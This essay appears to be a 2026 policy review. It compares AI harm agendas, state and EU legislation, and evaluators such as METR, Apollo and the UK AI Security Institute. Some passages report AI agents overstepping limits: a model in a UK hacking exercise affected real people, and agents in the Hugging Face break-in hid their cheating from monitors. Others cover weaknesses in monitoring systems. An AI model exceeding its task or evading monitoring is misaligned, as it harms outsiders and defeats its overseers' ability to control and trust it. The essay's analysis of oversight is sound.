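Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read headlines about its immediate risks, a third read headlines about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but the researchers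 had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. From the second experiment on, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi added those questions because they realised that "capability" mixed likelihood with impact. The table gives the average change in ratings after people read about existential risk.

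| Rating | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, only three of these changes were statistically significant: both increases for existential harm and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm. The only clear effect on views of immediate harm was therefore a small rise in concern. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

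The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments can't rule out a slight distraction, but a large one looks unlikely.

Rating scales are also a weak test of whether concern about one risk displaces concern about another, because a person can give every risk a high score, while a minister has to choose which bill to introduce. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing years of coverage, and even more different from having a lobbyist visit every month. Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence of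 what ordinary readers think shortly after reading the news, but they provide very little evidence about lawmakers.

Campaigners who fear catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, these campaigners will find more supporters by campaigning on both.

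### What legislatures have passed

American states have legislated far more on present harms than on frontier models. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 state AI laws that year, of which 67 restrict deepfakes. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts differently, puts the total at 159. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director (Brennen, 2026), counts another 109 by 1 July 2026. Fourteen of those regulate companion chatbots or similar products, and at least six limit how health insurers use AI. Only California and New York passed broad safety laws for frontier developers in 2025, and by July 2026 only Illinois was close to passing one.

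Discrimination, one of the harms that critics of the catastrophe agenda cared about most, is the exception. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues found that legislatures rejected or dropped all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination introduced that year. In 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection.

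Brennen and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which is a more obvious cause than displacement, although displacement would look the same. In December 2025 Trump also ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but listed child safety among the subjects that states should remain free to regulate. Legislators who wanted to pass an AI law therefore had good reason to choose chatbots and child safety over hiring algorithms. The administration opposed state laws on frontier models as well, so the discrimination bills did not fail because it preferred to regulate catastrophic risks. California and New York also passed laws on companion chatbots in the same year as their frontier laws, which at least shows that one legislature can do both.

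The evidence from federal documents is more mixed. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 of them from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, using classifications by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows some of the counts, and a document can appear in several rows.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
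|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Discrimination appears more than twice as often as AI that pursues its own goals, the danger most closely associated with effective altruism. But weapons and dangerous capabilities appear more often than discrimination, and hardly any documents deal with jobs. Officials seem to favour subjects that already have a department and a body of law, such as security, privacy and fraud. The counts include bills that never passed and give a minor clause the same weight as a major executive order, so they measure how much attention a danger gets,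 not how well people are protected from it. They also end six months before the Hugging Face break-in.

In Europe, the same amendment to the AI Act both strengthened and postponed protection from present harms. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. The ban includes "nudification" apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

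The ban followed an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, which had briefly let users create sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, soon after Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model had put powerful AI back in the news. Alarm about frontier models did not prevent a law against a present harm with identifiable victims. But UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began, and that three countries had not yet appointed the regulators the Act requires.

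The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, border control and biometric identification. They were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Someone rejected by a biased hiring system may therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) justifies the delay by the need to have technical standards ready and to make compliance easier for businesses, not by fear of extinction.

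These counts can't show what legislatures would have passed if nobody had talked about catastrophe. The states might have passed more laws on present harms, because members and staff would have had more time, or fewer, if general alarm about AI helped to get the deepfake and chatbot bills through. The large number of laws on present harms does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that attention to catastrophe leaves room for nothing else.

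### Money and research papers

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from late 2023, examined grants for signs that this attention had displaced work on present harms. Its author discloses working in AI governance and being closer to the people who worry about extinction. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters about extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ten American foundations then announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

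These figures make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but they end in 2023, before the largest increases in spending on catastrophic risk. Those increases would displace work on present harms only if a funder such as Ford switched, or if new donors funded work on catastrophic risk when they would otherwise have funded work on present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so the money it spends on alignment may have come from malaria programmes and not from research on bias.

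The same post compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for other AI topics. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches for existential risk rose, searches for copyright fell slightly and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose slightly. The author calls this weak evidence, since other events could have affected both sets of searches.

Neither AI safety nor AI ethics has driven the other out of academic conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 only on safety, 2,959 only on ethics and 609 that mixed them. But 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears, and it can't show how many students chose safety because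 it offered more jobs.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how far AI safety and AI ethics papers engage with each other's arguments. About 95% of the 3,555 papers they collected did not engage in any substantial way. Few papers rejected the other side's framing outright, but ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers.

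Yet the two camps often work on the same problems, including explaining a model's decisions, preventing misuse and training models on human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want them to start from these shared problems without pretending to agree on everything. *Mind the Gap!* proposes joint benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treats different groups fairly. It also suggests that bias auditors could use interpretability methods developed for safety. Where tools carry over like this, a grant for one agenda partly funds the other.

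Some subjects have no such overlap. A better interpretability method does not help a freelance writer who has lost work to a chatbot. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, cite research that found postings for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to manual-intensive work after ChatGPT appeared. They want safety research to cover labour, including support for displaced workers and payment for people whose work trains the models. Merging the agendas would help only if the combined field gave such subjects staff and money, and a smaller field can easily be neglected once it becomes part of a larger one.

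### Elites and closed meetings

The critics' best reply is that the main target was always the few officials, advisers and donors who decide, and may decide in private, what a summit discusses or what a draft bill contains. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

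The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, supports this reply. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Even the forum post treats this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to bias, misinformation and job losses. That division of labour was reasonable as long as somebody dealt with those harms, but Britain's own institute dropped bias as a focus in 2025. Ministers were then turning from safety in general towards national security, so fear of extinction is not the only possible cause.

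In 2023 a RAND researcher privately circulated a licensing plan in Congress, and no opinion survey would have detected it. If Congress takes up AI only once, the contents of such drafts matter more than the number of state laws on deepfakes. But if this influence is always hidden, no evidence could count against the critics' claim, so they need to say what traces it should leave.

Committee calendars are the most accessible source. The Hugging Face break-in became public on 21 July 2026, so researchers could compare the hours committees spent on discrimination, privacy and AI at work before and after that date. They would also need to count the total hours spent on AI and look for hearings that chairs had planned and then cancelled. Ministers' published diaries would allow a similar comparison of whom they met.

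Staff time would be more revealing but harder to measure. Researchers could compare congressional offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with similar offices that did not, to see whether the first group later sponsored fewer bills on present harms. They could also ask the British and American institutes how many people worked on each risk each year. The EU's AI Office would be a particularly good case because it both helps enforce the nudification ban and supervises the developers of the most powerful models. Displacement would occur if, after an alarming incident, the office moved investigators from enforcing the ban to supervising developers and did not replace them.

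## How well self-regulation, outside evaluators and public bodies have worked

Moving investigators between chatbots and frontier models helps only if they can find a fault and make the company fix it. Five questions help compare the bodies that do this work or want to. Do their staff have the technical skill to recognise a dangerous model? Can they see the model and the company's records of how it behaves? Are they independent of the companies they judge? Can they force a company to fix a problem or stop? Would the arrangement survive a new president, or a chief executive who regretted agreeing to it?

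### Brokers and nuclear plants

FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's standards body, does well on access and legal power. Its examiners can demand a broker's records, and it can fine or expel a firm. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. They also describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities.

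FINRA's critics mostly complain that it uses its power too little. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who thinks the fines are too low and that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional fine of a few million dollars than pay for compliance. Suppose compliance costs a brokerage $10 million a year, and FINRA catches a noncompliant firm one year in three and fines it $15 million. Breaking the rules then costs the firm an average of $5 million a year. FINRA would have to double the fine or catch offenders twice as often to eliminate the savings.

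FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", which warns investors away from them. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year. SLCG used public records of complaints, regulatory trouble and links to expelled firms to identify at least 13 that it said deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to judge brokers harshly, and one year is a short trial. But the SEC was supervising FINRA during that year, and FINRA still didn't use the label. An AI standards body could likewise have the legal power to fail models but never use it.

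The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities set up after Three Mile Island, has a better record. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends that AI companies adopt the nuclear industry's approach. He thinks each AI company is at the mercy of the others, because one reckless firm puts pressure on the rest to follow.

About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work and grades the plant. The chief executives of the other utilities learn the grade, and the industry's mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of colleagues. The institute keeps its reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but means the public cannot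 check them.

Pressure from colleagues was not always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility changed little until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The next year the institute gave the utility a scathing assessment of its management, and the utility's two top executives left.

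The institute and the NRC both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. American plants did become more reliable in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same period, so the institute can't take all the credit.

AI companies have some of what made the nuclear institute work. They have excellent engineers, and a disaster at one company would probably lead to strict rules for all of them. But most utilities served separate regions, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. Consumers are already suing four of them over alleged coordination. The biggest difference is that no American agency licenses frontier models, so no regulator could close a laboratory as the NRC closed Peach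 Bottom.

In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed something like the nuclear inspections. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Rivals would be skilled testers, but they would have a motive to exaggerate faults or copy what they saw, and nobody would have a duty to act on their findings.

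The testers would also be working with a less mature science. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them, and that results often come without uncertainty estimates. A certificate issued in March may no longer apply in June if the company has changed the model. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring than a single model on a single day. The nuclear institute does much the same when it watches how operators run a plant.

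### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing before release and protection for model weights. Nine more had joined by the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score how well all 16 had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

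The low score on weights may partly reflect secrecy. A company that guards its weights well has reason not to reveal how, and Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies disclosed. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check is of little use to the public, even if the company keeps it.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complains that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's criticisms and Dario Amodei's reply, which cites sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, supporting SB 53 and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were substantial. Anthropic also postponed a training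 run in November without any promise obliging it to, so its conduct may be better than its written policy. But outsiders can't rely on that, because they can't know what the company will do the next time waiting is expensive.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no enforcement mechanism either. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord may have had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI referred to it when they announced their new outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats OpenAI's reference as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act.

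But a vague promise can also replace a demanding one. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. The accord, signed 17 days later, called only for an independent external auditor. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November OpenAI described its programme as support for the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

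### METR at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR publicly criticised Anthropic's safety case well before it had staff inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. In May a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so in this case the evaluator was not penalised for disagreeing.

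METR published two more reviews in the autumn, both of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the risk that models would act against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

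If models are safe mostly because they are limited, they become less safe as they improve. The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had a similar result. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out nearly four months later, on 5 November, when METR had already published a summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

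METR worked under different terms each time:

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part; it did neither |
| Review of automated research, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |
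| Team of six with employee-like access, announced 15 October | Internal tools and conversations with staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or some details of model architecture | Redact information in narrow, predefined categories; no veto |

Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review, though they made minor changes to wording and method in response to its comments. Anthropic's veto over publication still mattered, because the public would have seen no sign of a vetoed review. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that under the newer terms, METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

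Most of Anthropic's evaluators have fewer rights than METR. Infobae describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company works with the consultancy Accenture and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

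Donors fund METR and committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, while the American government's institute had $10 million for 2024/25. METR refuses money from AI companies, which protects it from the most obvious conflict of interest but not from subtler ones. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that AI companies have hired people away from the groups that review them by offering more cash and equity. A reviewer who hopes for such a job may hesitate to embarrass the company. Nguyen proposes that the companies finance an independent grant-maker, which would pay the evaluators.

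Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes what METR's six-person team can see, but the team is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners are there by law and work for an agency that can order changes. If METR's team found something alarming and Anthropic disagreed, the team could publish a warning but could not stop a release.

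Deep access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so an evaluator needs strong security as well as good scientists.

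### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

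Depending on the job, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. All four will publish findings, but according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it works under, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow check as a broad one.

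Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that evaluators discover their blind spots by interviewing staff, who know what an outsider has failed to ask about.

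OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It is right about the standards, and a company can reasonably protect confidential work. But the rule on contacts works badly when an employee has noticed something that management would prefer to keep quiet, which is when outside evaluators are most useful. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI did all this voluntarily, but he also concludes that it does not meet the pledge.

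The four assessors differ in how independent they are. METR is funded by donations, and Transluce is a nonprofit. Apollo is now a for-profit company that offers monitoring software, so it might gain customers by finding a developer's monitoring inadequate. Goodfire is a start-up that took an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers. These interests could bias findings in different directions, which is a reason to use several assessors and to publish their conflicts of interest in full.

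There is good evidence that outsiders find real problems even on short visits. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in October. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. If two visitors could find such vulnerabilities in three weeks, a capable model or a malicious employee might too.

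An evaluator's findings do not oblige a company to fix the problems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to outsiders who need to know, and a legal duty to fix deficiencies. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, but a duty to fix deficiencies would need a further rule about what happens after a bad report.

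### The British and American institutes

Neither the British AI Security Institute nor America's CAISI can order a company to do anything. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the first such institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both tests models and regulates the market.

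Britain has spent far more on its institute than the United States has. The British institute started with dozens of researchers and around £100 million to last until 2030, while the American one had about a dozen staff in 2024. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) calls the British institute the best-funded government agency devoted to regularly evaluating the newest models.

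The institute was partly to blame for the incident behind its most important finding of 2026. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off.

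The institute therefore made the kind of mistake that hundreds of scientists criticised the companies for in October. But it published an account on 4 August and has stopped enabling internet access by default. Such public reporting is valuable because the companies' own explanations can favour them. In a letter on Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back.

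Taxpayer funding makes the institute more financially independent than most evaluators, but the British government has close ties to the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in model credits to the £100 million that ministers promised in October for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the prime minister on AI. None of this shows that the institute has softened a finding, and its staff wrote bluntly about the limits of current safety techniques in a November letter to Andy Burnham. But because the government needs the companies' help with the lab, it has a reason to avoid quarrelling with them over other projects.

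Politics has done the institute more visible damage than industry has. It first ended the institute's focus on bias, and then the Trump administration blocked the institute's early access to American models. More money and better scientists would not have prevented the block. The administration lifted it in October but could presumably impose it again, since Britain has no legal right to models that American companies have not yet released there.

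CAISI has had trouble for similar reasons. Chris Fall left in July after a short time as director, and Arvind Raman, who runs the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, became acting director. Fall gave no reason for leaving, but Kahn reports that CAISI was believed to have lost influence as departments fought over who should lead on AI. Such conditions make it hard to build expertise, because anyone who left a frontier company to work at CAISI would give up a large salary for a job that the next dispute might make pointless.

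### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

The only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties these rules impose.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
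| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |

California's law, SB 53, is the only one in force, so there is little record to judge. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of what reporting rules can do. OpenAI told the public two days after it noticed suspicious activity, within both California's deadline and New York's. Faster reporting would not have helped much, because the agents had finished their work nearly a week before anyone at OpenAI noticed. California's duty to report also may or may not have applied. SB 53 covers a loss of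 control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. But it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and the agents did hide their cheating.

Illinois's audits could do more, since an auditor might have noticed in advance that OpenAI could not see what thousands of its agents were doing. But the audits begin in 2028, which is too late if Amodei's September warning was right. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the audits may also become too lenient, as credit ratings did when issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

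Like FINRA's fines, New York's can be criticized as too small. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in revenue. A company would hardly notice the money, though it might fear the publicity or a lawsuit. States can also sue under broader laws. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in mid-November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has yet to test that allegation, but courts can order a company to hand over documents and change its conduct, which embedded assessors cannot do.

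The state laws don't depend on who runs a federal agency, and SB 53 has stayed in force despite President Trump's order to challenge burdensome state rules. Congress could still override all three laws at once. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced much state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than passing no bill, given how much state law it would have removed.

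### The arrangements compared

The table rates each arrangement on its record so far, and on its legal terms where it has hardly any record.

| Arrangement | Technical skill | Access | Independence | Power to enforce | Survival of political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Good | Strong: legal right to brokers' records | Mixed: industry pays, public members hold a majority | Strong on paper, used sparingly | Strong: set up under federal law |
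| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Strong | Strong: members open their plants | Weak: the industry reviews itself | Moderate, with the NRC behind it | Strong: in operation since 1979 |
| 2023 commitments and 2026 accord | Depends on each company | Weak: mostly what companies disclose | Weak | None | Weak |
| METR at Anthropic | Strong | Strong, but by invitation | Good: donors pay, Anthropic has no veto | None beyond publicity | Uncertain: Anthropic's choice |
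| OpenAI's assessors | Strong | Moderate: narrow assignments, restricted contacts | Mixed: two nonprofits and two companies | None beyond publicity | Uncertain: pilots of limited length |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong, despite its own containment failure | Moderate: voluntary, and Washington has blocked it | Good on money, close to industry | None | Mixed: more money, but changed priorities |
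| CAISI | Uncertain: small early staff, unstable leadership | Moderate: voluntary agreements | Good on money, exposed to politics | None | Weak |
| State laws | Little record | Weak until the Illinois audits begin | Good, though auditors' pay may matter | Moderate: binding duties, small fines | Uncertain: Congress could override them |
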